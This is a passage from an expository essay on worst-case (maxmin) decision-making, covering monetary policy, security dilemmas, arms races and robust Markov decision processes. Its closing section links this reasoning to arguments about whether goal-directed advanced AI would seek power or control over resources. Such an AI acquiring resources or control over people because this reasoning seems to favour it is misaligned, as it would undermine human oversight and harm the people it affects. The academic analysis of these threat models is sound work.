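The numerator does not depend on the direction of the error, but the denominator shrinks as $\rho$ approaches 1. Persistent shocks build up, so a response that is slightly too weak leaves the bank further off target for longer.

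Suppose $\rho$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. If the bank responds with the midpoint, 0.7, the added loss is 0.21 when shocks are very persistent and only 0.05 when they are not. The maxmin bank raises its response to 0.77, which makes both losses 0.09. Here doubt strengthens the response even though the range is symmetrical.

Doubt about how the economy behaves also more than quadruples the value of the instrument, whereas doubt about the instrument itself reduced it. A best-guess bank that takes $\rho$ to be 0.7 expects an added loss of 0.96 if it does nothing and none if it responds correctly, so the instrument is worth 0.96 to it. In the maxmin bank's worst case, doing nothing adds 4.26 and the best response adds 0.09, so the instrument is worth 4.17.

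Barlevy points out that a bank that minimizes its average loss would also respond by more than the midpoint if its beliefs were symmetrical, so worst-case planning isn't the source of this asymmetry. In this example, such a bank would choose 0.74 if it thought every value of $\rho$ equally likely, and 0.82 if it thought $\rho$ was either 0.5 or 0.9 with even odds. Averaging over whole models can also produce a stronger response. Pearlman (2019) describes a bank that weights several models by their forecasting record instead of planning for the worst, and its rule is more aggressive than the rules designed for single models.

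When a bank doubts the trade-off between its two aims, as in Giannoni's work, whether its response is "stronger" can depend on which aim one looks at. In Barlevy's simplified version, inflation is $\pi=\lambda y+x$, where $y$ is now the output gap, and the bank dislikes movements in either. The worst case is a low $\lambda$, because output then has to fall a long way to bring inflation down. If the bank cares equally about both and estimates $\lambda$ at 1, it lets a shock of size 1 raise inflation by 0.5. If it fears that $\lambda$ could be as low as 0.5, it lets inflation rise by 0.8, protecting output more aggressively and doing less about inflation.

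A real bank has all these doubts at once. Onatski and Williams combined doubts about coefficients, shocks and the quality of early data in one calculation. When they treated an unstable economy as unlikely, the maxmin rule was close to the rule of a bank without doubts, though it still meant stronger intervention than the Federal Reserve's estimated behaviour.

### Letting the least likely model decide

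Barlevy's bank also shows maxmin at its least attractive. If the interest rate's effect lies between 0.01 and 1, the bank responds with 1.98 times the shock, and its worst miss is 98 per cent of the shock. If the lower end moves to −0.01, the same response could miss by 102 per cent, so the bank does nothing and misses by exactly 100 per cent. If the true effect is 0.5, the strong response would hit the target almost exactly. The bank gives up that result to reduce its worst miss by 2 percentage points, and Barlevy concedes that a minor consideration is driving the decision.

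Svensson (2007) raised the general objection that the models at the edges of the set determine the decision, even though they might turn out to be extremely unlikely if one did assign probabilities. Barlevy replies in a second paper, *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (2010), that the bank adopted maxmin because it couldn't assign probabilities, so nobody can call the worst case unlikely. He adds that a policy designed for the worst case usually does nearly as well in similar cases.

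Christopher Sims suggested testing such a reply by working out which beliefs would make the robust policy best on average, and then asking whether the bank finds them plausible. The maxmin bank that allows for effects between 0.2 and 1.2 acts as if there were an 86 per cent chance that the effect is 0.2 and a 14 per cent chance that it is 1.2. The bank that allows for effects between −0.1 and 2.1 does nothing, as if it were 95 per cent sure that a higher interest rate slightly raises inflation, which few central bankers would believe.

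Barlevy's reply is convincing for dangers that have no historical record. It is weaker when the bank has estimated its range from past data, because the same data show which values in the range fit poorly, and maxmin discards that information.

Sims's test can't always be applied. Barlevy describes a hiker who falls asleep in a forest one mile from a straight road and wakes up not knowing which direction the road is in. Walking out a mile and then around in a circle will reach the road within 7.28 miles, and the route with the shortest worst-case distance will reach it within 6.40. No beliefs about the direction of the road would make that second route the shortest on average. So the maxmin hiker, unlike the maxmin bank, doesn't act like a best-guess agent with pessimistic beliefs.

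Sims's main objection is that maxmin violates the sure-thing principle. Under that principle, someone who would prefer one action to another however an uncertain event turned out should also prefer it before knowing the outcome. Raiffa's coin can produce a violation. When the known urn has 49 winning balls, a maxmin agent who has seen the coin land prefers that urn to the bet the coin picked, whichever side came up. But before the toss, the agent prefers letting the coin choose the colour to betting on the known urn. Someone who knows this can sometimes lead the agent through a series of trades on which it is almost certain to lose. Sims therefore recommends that policymakers settle on subjective probabilities and minimize their average loss.

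Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein went further in 2009, listing other anomalies in the behaviour of ambiguity-averse agents and concluding that economists should reject the preferences that produce them. They also pointed out that Ellsberg's results have other explanations and don't confirm all the conditions that lead to maxmin. Marciano Siniscalchi replied that "no fundamental canon of rationality" obliges everyone to find these anomalies disturbing. Barlevy agrees, and adds that even agents who maximize expected utility are vulnerable to some kinds of losing trades.

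Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that maxmin was too pessimistic, and proposed minimizing the largest regret instead. Regret is the difference between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded in the same state of the world. The bank that doubts the sign of its instrument would still do nothing under this rule. Unless the instrument's effect is exactly zero, some interest rate would have hit the target, so the bank's regret is as large as its loss. In other problems maxmin and minimax regret often lead to different choices, but Barlevy notes that macroeconomists had hardly studied regret.

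Barlevy, like the economist Charles Manski, concludes that no criterion is inherently correct when the probabilities are unknown, and that the choice depends on the policymaker's tastes. This seems reasonable for a hiker or a miller, but it is harder to accept for a central bank, which chooses on behalf of people who may worry less about the worst case than its governors do, and who are harmed if it does nothing.

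## States that plan for the worst about their rivals

In March 1903, the British officer W. G. Nicholson advised his government on whether to extend a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. Russia might build a line to the same region. If only Britain built, Nicholson wrote, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive advantage and Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build.

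Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes this memorandum and objects that Nicholson never mentioned a fourth outcome, in which neither side builds. The omission would make no difference to a maxmin planner, because adding a good outcome to the option of not building doesn't change its worst case. That worst case is still a Russian line with no British line to offset it, while the worst result of building is wasted money.

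The fourth outcome can matter a great deal to a best-guess planner. Suppose that the railway costs Britain 2, that it brings an advantage worth 1 if Russia has no line, and that an unopposed Russian line would leave Britain worse off by 6.

| | Russia builds | Russia does not build | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain builds | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Britain does not build | −6 | 0 | −6 |

With these figures, a best-guess planner builds only if the chance of a Russian line is above one in five, while a maxmin planner builds however small the chance is. If the advantage were worth more than the cost of the railway, both planners would build regardless of what they expected Russia to do. Nicholson's conclusion fits maxmin, but he gave no figures, so we can't be sure that he reasoned that way.

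A railway that helps Britain defend India also carries British troops towards Russia. When the two empires divided Persia into spheres of influence, the Russians asked for assurances that Britain would not build threatening railways in its sphere. This is a security dilemma, because what protects Britain also threatens Russia. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, trace the idea to John Herz in 1950 and Herbert Butterfield in 1951.

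Jervis points out that private citizens can usually protect themselves without alarming anyone except criminals, for example by putting bars on their windows or moving to a safer neighbourhood. But a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Before the First World War, the British thought Germany's new fleet was directed against them, and often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of the British navy.

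### The stag hunt

Jervis starts from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter would most like to share the stag. The second-best outcome is to catch a rabbit while the others wait, the third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and the worst is to wait while someone else chases one. For states, waiting for the stag corresponds to staying disarmed, and chasing a rabbit corresponds to arming.

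Take two players, give the four outcomes payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and let $p$ be the probability that the other player cooperates. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 4p+(1-p)=1+3p, \qquad \text{defect: } 3p+2(1-p)=2+p.$$

A best-guess player cooperates if $p$ is above one half. A maxmin player who can't rule out defection never cooperates, because cooperating guarantees only 1 and defecting guarantees 2. Raiffa's coin doesn't help, because any chance of cooperating lowers the guarantee below 2. Even a maxmin player who is sure that $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.9 will defect, since cooperation guarantees 2.2 and defection 2.4. A maxmin player would cooperate only if the lowest $p$ in the model set were above one half.

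Jervis observes that each player would like the others to lose the power to defect, and would give up the same power in return. A best-guess player who puts $p$ at 0.75 expects 3.25 from cooperating, and so would give up as much as 0.75 to make the other's cooperation certain. The maxmin player would give up as much as 2, because it can otherwise guarantee itself only 2. If a rabbit were worth 3 even when both players chased rabbits, the maxmin player's limit would fall to 1, while the best-guess player's would stay at 0.75. As in the mill example, a better fallback narrows the gap between what the two players would give up for control.

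A player who defects in a stag hunt can protect itself either by depending less on others or by taking control of them. A hunter who chases a rabbit gives up a share of the stag for a smaller meal that depends less on anyone else. A state that arms may be trying to take control of its neighbours. A maxmin player defects in both cases because defection has the better worst payoff. The stag hunt therefore explains why a worst-case planner won't rely on partners, but not why it would want to dominate them.

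Worst-case planning does not always favour defection. Jervis compares the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, which differ only in how the players rank the four outcomes.

| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |
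| Maxmin player | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Best-guess player cooperates if | $p$ is above ½ | Never | $p$ is below ½ |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives a player a better result whatever the other does, so planning for the worst doesn't change the choice. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, like a ruinous war between two states. A maxmin player therefore always gives way, while a player who acts on a best guess stands firm if the other will probably back down. A real rival who knows that a player plans for the worst can exploit this by standing firm. Jervis gives the example of the French president Charles de Gaulle, who got his way by threatening to break up the Common Market, which his partners valued too much to lose.

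### Who can afford to wait

Jervis argues that the security dilemma comes mainly from the fear of cooperating alone, the outcome worth 1 in the stag hunt. This outcome is worse for some states than for others. After the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, Britain had the sea around it and stable politics at home, so it could ignore small wars on the Continent and wait until an aggressor's aims were clear before stopping it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would be in grave danger if it waited that long, and a revolution abroad might spread to its own people. Its foreign minister, Metternich, therefore claimed that great powers had a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states. British leaders didn't need this doctrine and rejected it.

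The stag hunt can represent the difference. If a state gets 1.5 instead of 1 when it cooperates alone, a best-guess planner needs $p$ to be above only one third to cooperate. A maxmin planner still defects, because 1.5 is less than 2. If that payoff is above 2, both planners cooperate whatever they expect, because cooperation is then better against either move. A worst-case planner can therefore be as peaceful as any other, but only if betrayal would harm it less than an arms race.

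Insurance can have the same effect. In the 1970s, diplomats proposed guaranteeing white residents who left Rhodesia fair payment for their property. Jervis expected the guarantee to persuade more of them to stay, because it would make waiting safer. Without it, each would want to leave before the others did, since those who left late would get less for their houses and farms.

Some ways of making a state safe, however, frighten other states. A state that is safe because it is stronger than all the others also has a secure base from which to attack them. Jervis prefers mostly passive protection, which would let a state survive being cheated but wouldn't let it use its position to threaten anyone.

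### Walls and weapons

According to Jervis, whether states can find such protection depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell the two apart.

The balance between attack and defence partly determines how an arms race will go. Suppose one state spends 100 on forces that could attack, and that it and its neighbour can each offset a unit of the other's spending with half a unit of their own. The neighbour spends 50, the first state answers with 25, and the replies shrink until the two have spent about 133 and 67. If offsetting each unit took 1.2 units, the replies would grow from 120 to 144 and so on until one side ran out of money. In a crisis, if attacking is easier than defending, a state that expects war also has reason to strike first.

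If other states can recognize defensive weapons, a peaceful state can protect itself without causing alarm. Fortresses are the clearest example, because they can't advance into foreign territory. Russia adopted a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder to supply an invasion in either direction. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
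|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | States can become safe only by threatening others, and arms races and first strikes are likely | Arming alarms others, but by less than it protects, so peaceful states can often be safe together |
| Attack and defence look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still succeed | Peaceful states are safe, and aggressors give themselves away |

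Jervis thinks most of history resembles the top right corner. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left, but largely because its leaders were mistaken. They expected a short war in which whoever attacked first would win, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the leaders had known this, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches.

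These conditions decide whether a worst-case planner has a safe option like the miller's job in town. A state that can hold its border with cheap fortifications can guarantee its safety without predicting what its neighbours will do. An equally pessimistic state that no fortification could protect can raise its guaranteed value only by weakening its neighbours or attacking first. Germany before 1914 lay between France and Russia and did not expect to hold off both at once, so it planned to defeat one of them quickly.

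Offensive and defensive measures are often hard to tell apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 would have been impossible without anti-aircraft weapons, which seem purely defensive. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could no longer come to their aid. With nuclear weapons, even defending a city can be a threat, because if each side's safety rests on its ability to retaliate, a state that could protect its own population would be free to attack.

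Governments have sometimes negotiated a defensive balance. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the Pacific. Japan could then hope to defeat the American fleet only near Japan's own coast, and the American fleet had no protected bases from which to attack Japan. But the treaty left the Philippines, then an American possession, open to Japanese attack.

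### Does fear require dominance?

Realist theorists of international politics disagree about how far to carry worst-case planning. According to Jervis in *Theories of International Relations*, offensive realists believe that states must plan for the worst and seek regional dominance, even if they are content with what they have. Defensive realists reply that building up arms as fast as possible is expensive and can frighten harmless neighbours, which leaves the state worse off. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* describes defensive realists as satisficers, who think that states stop once they feel reasonably secure, and offensive realists as maximizers.

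The political scientist John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, starts from five assumptions in his interview in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006). States have no authority above them, they want to survive, they act rationally, they all have some ability to attack, and they can never be certain of one another's intentions. A state that wrongly trusts its neighbour has nobody to call for help. He concludes that the best way to survive is to be so powerful that no other state dares to attack.

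The first part of this argument resembles the maxmin rule, because the possibility that a neighbour is hostile stays in the model set however friendly the neighbour seems. But the conclusion follows only if seeking power also has a better worst case than alternatives such as building defences, relying on deterrence or staying out of the way, which depends on how other states respond.

Mearsheimer assumes the worst about other states' intentions, but he defends his advice on Iraq by weighing costs and benefits, so he doesn't decide on wars by maxmin alone. Interviewers asked him whether uncertainty about the future justified a preventive war to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. He said that ideally only the United States would have such weapons, but that he had preferred containment, even if that meant living with a nuclear Iraq, because the war would be a disaster and Iraq could not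 use the weapons against America without inviting its own destruction. He had also predicted that an invasion would make Iran and North Korea try harder to get nuclear weapons, and says that it did. As with the neighbour's canal, the attempt at control created this danger.

### How best-guess states can end up armed

Fear can also lead to an arms race between states that use ordinary probabilities. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) explains a model by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström in which most states want to arm only if their rival does, a few aggressive ones would arm anyway, and no state knows which kind it faces.

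A few aggressors can set off a spiral of fear, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 per cent of states always arm. Another 15 per cent are nervous and will arm if there is at least a 10 per cent chance that their rival will, so they arm too. That raises the chance to 25 per cent, which is enough for a further 25 per cent of states to arm. The chance is now 50 per cent, and if that is enough for the rest, every state arms, although 90 per cent of them would have preferred that nobody did. If the nervous group needed a 20 per cent chance instead, the spiral would never start. Maxmin states would arm in either case, because their rival might be armed.

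Acharya and Ramsay show that the doubt can be much smaller. In their model, two countries both want security, but neither is quite sure how strong the advantage of defence is. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if attack has the advantage and a stag hunt if defence does. One country observes the balance exactly, and the other observes it with an error of at most $\xi$. Each then thinks the other's reading is equally likely to lie anywhere within $\xi$ of its own.

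Suppose mutual arming in the stag hunt is worth 2.2 instead of 2. A country will now cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. A country with a very low reading is sure that attack has the advantage, so it arms. A country whose reading is at the upper edge of this range arms too. Half of the other's possible readings lie below the edge, where the other would arm, so the chance of cooperation is at most one half. The same reasoning applies to readings up to $\xi/11$ higher. This moves the edge up, and the argument repeats from there.

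Repeating these steps moves the edge past every possible reading, so neither country ever cooperates, even if both are certain that they are in a stag hunt and that the other is certain too. Acharya and Ramsay suggest treating these layers of doubt as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them. The result also depends on the payoffs. If mutual arming were worth 1.8, an even chance that the other country cooperates would be enough for a country to cooperate, and the chain of doubt would soon stop.

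They then let the countries talk before acting. If only one country can speak and it has a limited list of messages, talking changes nothing. Under some conditions, it also fails when both can speak. Baliga and Sjöström had found that talking can help when each country is unsure of the other's cost of arming, so whether it helps depends on what the two sides are unsure about.

Some arming requires no doubt about intentions at all. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, studies two states that know each other's aims and can see each other's weapons at the end of each period. An attacker wins if it has at least $m$ times as many weapons as the defender. Both states build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit, which happens at the smallest whole number above

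$$\frac{1}{m-1}.$$

If an attacker needs three times the defender's force, each state stops building up at one unit of force. At a ratio of 1.5, each stops at three units, and at 1.1, each stops at eleven. In a version of the model where neither side can be sure of winning, the states may fight at once if building up to a stable level would cost too much.

### When war is the greater unknown

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that states are worst off when attack is neither very hard nor very easy, whereas the models above make an advantage for attack look bad for everyone. If defence has a strong advantage, states can keep the peace with little spending on arms. As attack becomes easier, they must spend more to deter each other. If attack becomes very easy, war is likely, but it tends to be short and decisive, and the winner no longer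 needs to arm against the loser. Average welfare therefore falls and then rises as attack becomes easier, but it is highest when defence has a strong advantage.

In the simplest version of their model, each state has resources of 1 and spends $a$ of them on arms. Its expected payoffs are

$$\text{war: } 1-a+\frac{P\,w}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{peace: } \frac{1-a+g/2}{1-\delta},$$

where $P$ is the chance of winning, $w$ is what winning is worth in each period after the costs of war, $g$ is the value of the issues in dispute, and $\delta$ is the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the current one. The loser gets nothing more. With $\delta=0.9$, $g=0.4$, $w=1.7$ and an even chance of winning, war is worth $9.5-a$ and peace $12-10a$. Peace is better as long as it takes less than about 28 per cent of each state's resources to keep it.

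A maxmin state would agree if it knew that the odds were even. If its chance of winning could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the guaranteed value of war falls to $4.4-a$, and the state would accept a peace that took up to 84 per cent of its resources, as long as its arms were sure to deter the rival. So when peace is more predictable than war, pessimism favours peace, even if it takes most of the state's resources. This is the opposite of the usual picture, in which the worst-case planner strikes first.

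Bressler and colleagues also warn that leaders have often overestimated the advantage of attack. They did so in the Japanese invasion of Korea in 1592 and the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, both of which became long wars of attrition. Bressler and colleagues note that states can remove the burdens of rivalry without fighting if they agree to form a federation.

Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied how uncertainty about a war's outcome affects whether it starts, taking into account other countries that might join in. According to a summary in Chicago Policy Review, *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), they found that states stay out of a war when its outcome is uncertain. This fits ambiguity aversion, but a state that dislikes risk might do the same, so the finding doesn't show that governments use the maxmin rule.

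The states in the arming models above all use ordinary probabilities. Auction theory offers a closer formal match. *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition* studies contests such as lobbying, in which the losers also pay. In an all-pay auction, ambiguity-averse contestants who value the prize highly bid more than they would with ordinary probabilities, while those who value it little bid less. In a war of attrition, where each side keeps spending until one gives up, ambiguity aversion may make everyone bid less. If rival states behave like these contestants, fear could make the most determined ones spend more on control and the others withdraw. But unlike a losing lobby, a state that drops out of an arms race may be conquered, and so lose more than the prize.

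### A rival who can answer

In the stag hunt, the imagined opponent responds to cooperation by defecting. A real hunter who did that would get a rabbit worth 3 instead of a share of the stag worth 4. Moving first is a disadvantage against the imagined opponent, but if the other hunter has these preferences and can see what the first one does, the first hunter can stay at the post and expect to share the stag.

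A worst-case planner can take this into account by putting the rival's possible motives into the model set, instead of every move the rival could make. In the Seistan railway case, suppose that Russia might be determined to build, might never build, or might build only if Britain does. Britain still builds, because it would lose 6 if it held back and Russia was determined. If Britain could rule out a determined Russia, building would guarantee −2 and not building would guarantee 0. The maxmin choice would then be not to build, and neither country would build, which is the outcome Nicholson left out.

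States can try to rule out the worst motives by giving each other evidence. Suppose that lasting cooperation is worth 3 to a peaceful state, and that the chance to exploit a trusting neighbour is worth 1 to an aggressive one. Only the peaceful state would then give up weapons worth 2 to win its neighbour's trust. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) proves that such sacrifices can work as signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's theory in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects.

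Kydd's states update probabilities, so a signal that makes aggression seem less likely is useful to them even if some doubt remains. A maxmin state would cooperate only if the signal removed the dangerous models from its set. It would also be reluctant to send such a signal, since in the worst case the other side ignores it.

The interviewers argued to Mearsheimer that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had gradually reassured the West by cutting the forces most useful for a surprise attack. Mearsheimer replied that the West relaxed because the Soviet Union was collapsing, and that nobody had explained how a state can prove its future intentions. Both explanations could be partly true, because a state that gives up its means of attack becomes less dangerous whatever it intends.

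A real rival can also retaliate, which gives states a reason to hold back that the fear of being left behind ignores. Balsgaard adds this to Baliga and Sjöström's model by letting the states meet again and again. Take the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and let next year's payoff count for $\delta$ times this year's. An aggressive state that stays unarmed gets 3 a year. If it arms, it gets 4 for one year and then 2 a year once its rival has armed too, so it does better to stay unarmed if $\delta$ is above one half. If a share $s$ of rivals are pacifists who would never arm, the condition becomes

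$$\delta(1-s)>\tfrac12.$$

At $\delta=0.8$, aggressive states arm when more than 37.5 per cent of their possible rivals are pacifists. Balsgaard also finds in the full model that more pacifists make peaceful cooperation harder. Fear of provoking a rival may also help explain why so few countries have built nuclear weapons.

Repeating the game helps a maxmin state less if it can't rule out a permanently hostile rival. In a repeated stag hunt, it could cooperate for one year and then copy its rival. It would lose at most 1, once, and might gain 2 more every year than under mutual arming. But the guaranteed value is still slightly lower than from arming at the start, so it arms. Jervis recommends breaking large agreements into a series of small ones, which makes that first loss smaller. A best-guess state would then need only a little trust to begin, but a strict maxmin state would refuse as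 long as any loss was possible.

A real rival is also afraid, so a state can sometimes become safer by making its rival safer. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because its leaders would then have less reason to fire them early in a crisis. When Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, he also assured John F. Kennedy that he knew a Soviet attack on the United States couldn't succeed, so that the Americans would see no need to strike first. Such gestures would be pointless against the imagined opponent, because it isn't afraid.

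Even a sincere leader can't bind a successor, and Jervis accepts that inspections can't show what another government will want in ten years. But inspections can give warning. A state that would have time to rearm could survive misplaced trust, which raises its payoff from cooperating when its rival doesn't. If the warning came early enough, even a state that planned for the worst could risk cooperating with a rival it didn't trust.

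## An agent planning many steps ahead: power as protection against surprise

Someone planning a career or a voyage makes a long series of choices, sees how each turns out, and has to judge each move partly by the position it will leave them in. Small doubts about each move can add up to a large doubt about the whole plan. That larger doubt can lead a worst-case planner to give up a long effort to gain power, but it can also lead the same planner to place a very high value on reaching a safer position.

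The standard model of such planning is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a list of states, a list of actions, rewards and transition probabilities. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and earns a reward $r(s,a,s')$. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ times as much as one today, where $\gamma$ is below 1. The highest expected total that the agent can reach from a state, $V(s)$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

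$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out a worst-case version at about the same time. They replaced the known probabilities for each state and action with a set of candidates, $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, and let the imagined opponent choose from it:

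$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

### An opponent that moves at every step

The robust equation gives the true guaranteed value only if the model set is rectangular. Iyengar describes rectangularity as a form of independence, in which the opponent's choice at one step does not limit its later choices. The opponent can therefore pick the worst probabilities afresh at each step.

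Rectangularity can remove a hedge and so give a maxmin agent a reason to pay for control. Suppose the agent makes two 100-dollar bets on the unknown urn, which holds between 40 and 60 red balls out of 100. It bets on red today and black tomorrow. If the urn stays the same, the two bets together are worth 100 dollars whatever it contains, because an urn with fewer red balls has more black ones. A rectangular opponent can refill the urn overnight, so it puts in 40 red balls today and 60 tomorrow. Each bet is then worth 40 dollars, and the pair only 80. An offer to fix the urn at 50 balls of each colour on both days would be worth nothing to the agent in the first case and up to 20 dollars in the second.

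Randomizing with Raiffa's coin doesn't help against this opponent either. In the robust equation the opponent chooses the worst case separately for each action, so randomizing between red and black still guarantees only 40 dollars. Iyengar proves that in this model the agent never needs to randomize. Nilim and El Ghaoui find that it also no longer matters who moves first, because an opponent that can already choose the worst case for every action gains nothing from seeing the agent's plan.

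Researchers accept these drawbacks largely because the alternative is so hard to compute. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that, without any restriction on the model set, even approximating the worst-case cost of a single policy is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. It also notes that the usual form of rectangularity can make policies too conservative, and lists weaker forms. In one of them, the opponent must choose the probabilities for each state without knowing the agent's action, so flipping the coin helps again. Nilim and El Ghaoui would have preferred to treat the probabilities as unknown but fixed, because such sets are easier to estimate from data. They instead solve the version with changing probabilities, which may overstate the danger but cannot understate it.

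### Flying towards a storm

In June 2000 and June 2001, bad weather caused about 80 per cent of air-traffic delay in the United States. Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong applied the robust equation to this problem in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, using a simulated flight of 360 nautical miles with a storm forecast across the direct route. The pilot gets a weather update every 15 minutes. The best estimate is that a current storm will persist until the next update with probability 0.80, and that a clear sky will turn stormy with probability 0.25. Both estimates come from counts of 100 past cases, and the model set contains all the probabilities that fit those counts well enough.

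The traditional method assumes that the aircraft can't cross the forecast storm and sends it round, which causes a delay of 51.5 per cent of the normal flight. If the aircraft flies towards the storm, ready to turn if it persists, the average delay is only 8.02 per cent, provided the estimated probabilities are exactly right. Nilim and colleagues consider such precision almost impossible, and put the realistic delay at 25.1 per cent or more for a planner who trusts the estimates. With errors in the probabilities, their robust policy had almost 10 per cent less delay than the ordinary one. The robust policy took 8.32 seconds to compute, and the ordinary one took 3.83.

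The pilot can't affect the storm. The robust policy protects the flight by choosing headings that still allow a turn, rather than by keeping as far from the storm as possible. An opponent that could make the storm certain would force the aircraft to take the whole detour, so the saving depends on past data that rule this out.

### Ten steps up, or ten years of danger

An invented example shows how doubts about single steps build up. A courtier can become chief minister in ten steps, such as winning over the treasurer and outlasting a rival. Each step succeeds with a probability between 0.9 and 0.99, with a best guess of 0.95, and a single failure ends the attempt. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the plan is worth

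$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60 \ \text{ on the best guess, and }\ 0.9^{10}\approx 0.35 \ \text{ guaranteed}.$$

A quiet post in the provinces is worth 0.5 for certain. The worst-case courtier takes it, but the best-guess courtier starts to climb, and would do so for any climb of up to 13 steps. The worst-case courtier would turn down the post only for a climb of six steps or fewer.

Now suppose there is no post, and the ten steps are ten dangerous years at court, which the courtier survives with the same probabilities. Staying put is worth 0.60 on the best guess and 0.35 in the worst case. The courtier could end the danger with a single bid for command of the palace guard, which succeeds with probability 0.85 on the best guess and 0.8 in the worst case.

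| | Best guess | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Climb to power in ten steps | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Post in the provinces | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stay put through ten dangerous years | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| One bid for command of the guard | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The bid gains 0.25 on the best guess and 0.45 in guaranteed value, so the worst-case courtier would give up almost twice as much for it as a courtier who relies on the best guess. This courtier refused power earlier because of doubts about the bid. The same doubts now apply to the alternative, which makes power more attractive. Fleeing across the border would be worth exactly as much as seizing power if it had the same odds and led to an equally good life.

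The extra eagerness for safety doesn't keep growing as the danger lasts longer. Over thirty years, the bid adds 0.64 to the best-guess value and 0.76 to the guaranteed value. The difference between the two courtiers has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.12, because by then even the best-guess courtier expects staying to end badly.

A courtier who plans for the worst case can still prefer the climb if the retreat stays open. If a courtier who fails can still take the post in the provinces, the climb guarantees about $0.35+0.65\times 0.5=0.67$, which is more than the 0.5 from taking the post at once. A safe fallback, like the aircraft's chance to turn, makes it less dangerous to try for something better.

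So far the opponent has been free to make every step as bad as possible. Grand-Clément covers a non-rectangular model set called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", in which only a limited number of things can go wrong. If at most three of the courtier's ten steps could be as bad as 0.9 and the rest were at 0.95, the climb would guarantee 0.51, and the worst-case courtier would choose it over the post. With four bad steps, the guarantee would fall to 0.48 and the courtier would choose the post again.

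### Money for a taxi

Command of the guard and a way across the border are both power in the sense that they help the courtier survive, but only command of the guard is power over other people. Levinstein and Rushing (2023) make this distinction in *Robustness and Resource Control* to examine the common argument that almost any advanced AI with goals of its own would seek power at humanity's expense.

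An agent's power is goal-robust if it puts the agent in a good position to reach its goal in many different circumstances. If two people are taking a bus to the airport, the one with money for a taxi has more of this power, because that person can still get there if the bus breaks down. Chess players seek it when they take control of the centre before they know how they will win. Resource control power is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, which includes directing what other people do. Presidents and heads of large companies have this kind of power.

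Levinstein and Rushing think that nearly any agent with a distant goal has reason to seek goal-robust power. They deny that this establishes a drive to control resources, because the most robust position depends on the goal and on what the agent can already do. Someone who wants 100,000 followers on Twitter could become famous, get rich and pay people to follow, learn to write scathing posts, or take over the world and force people to follow. Control also gets in the way of other aims. Most people would accept an easy 10 million dollars, but many would avoid becoming president. A machine built to calculate the digits of pi might try to seize the world's chip factories, but it might find it safer to ensure that an economy exists that can produce chips, improve their design and survive environmental damage.

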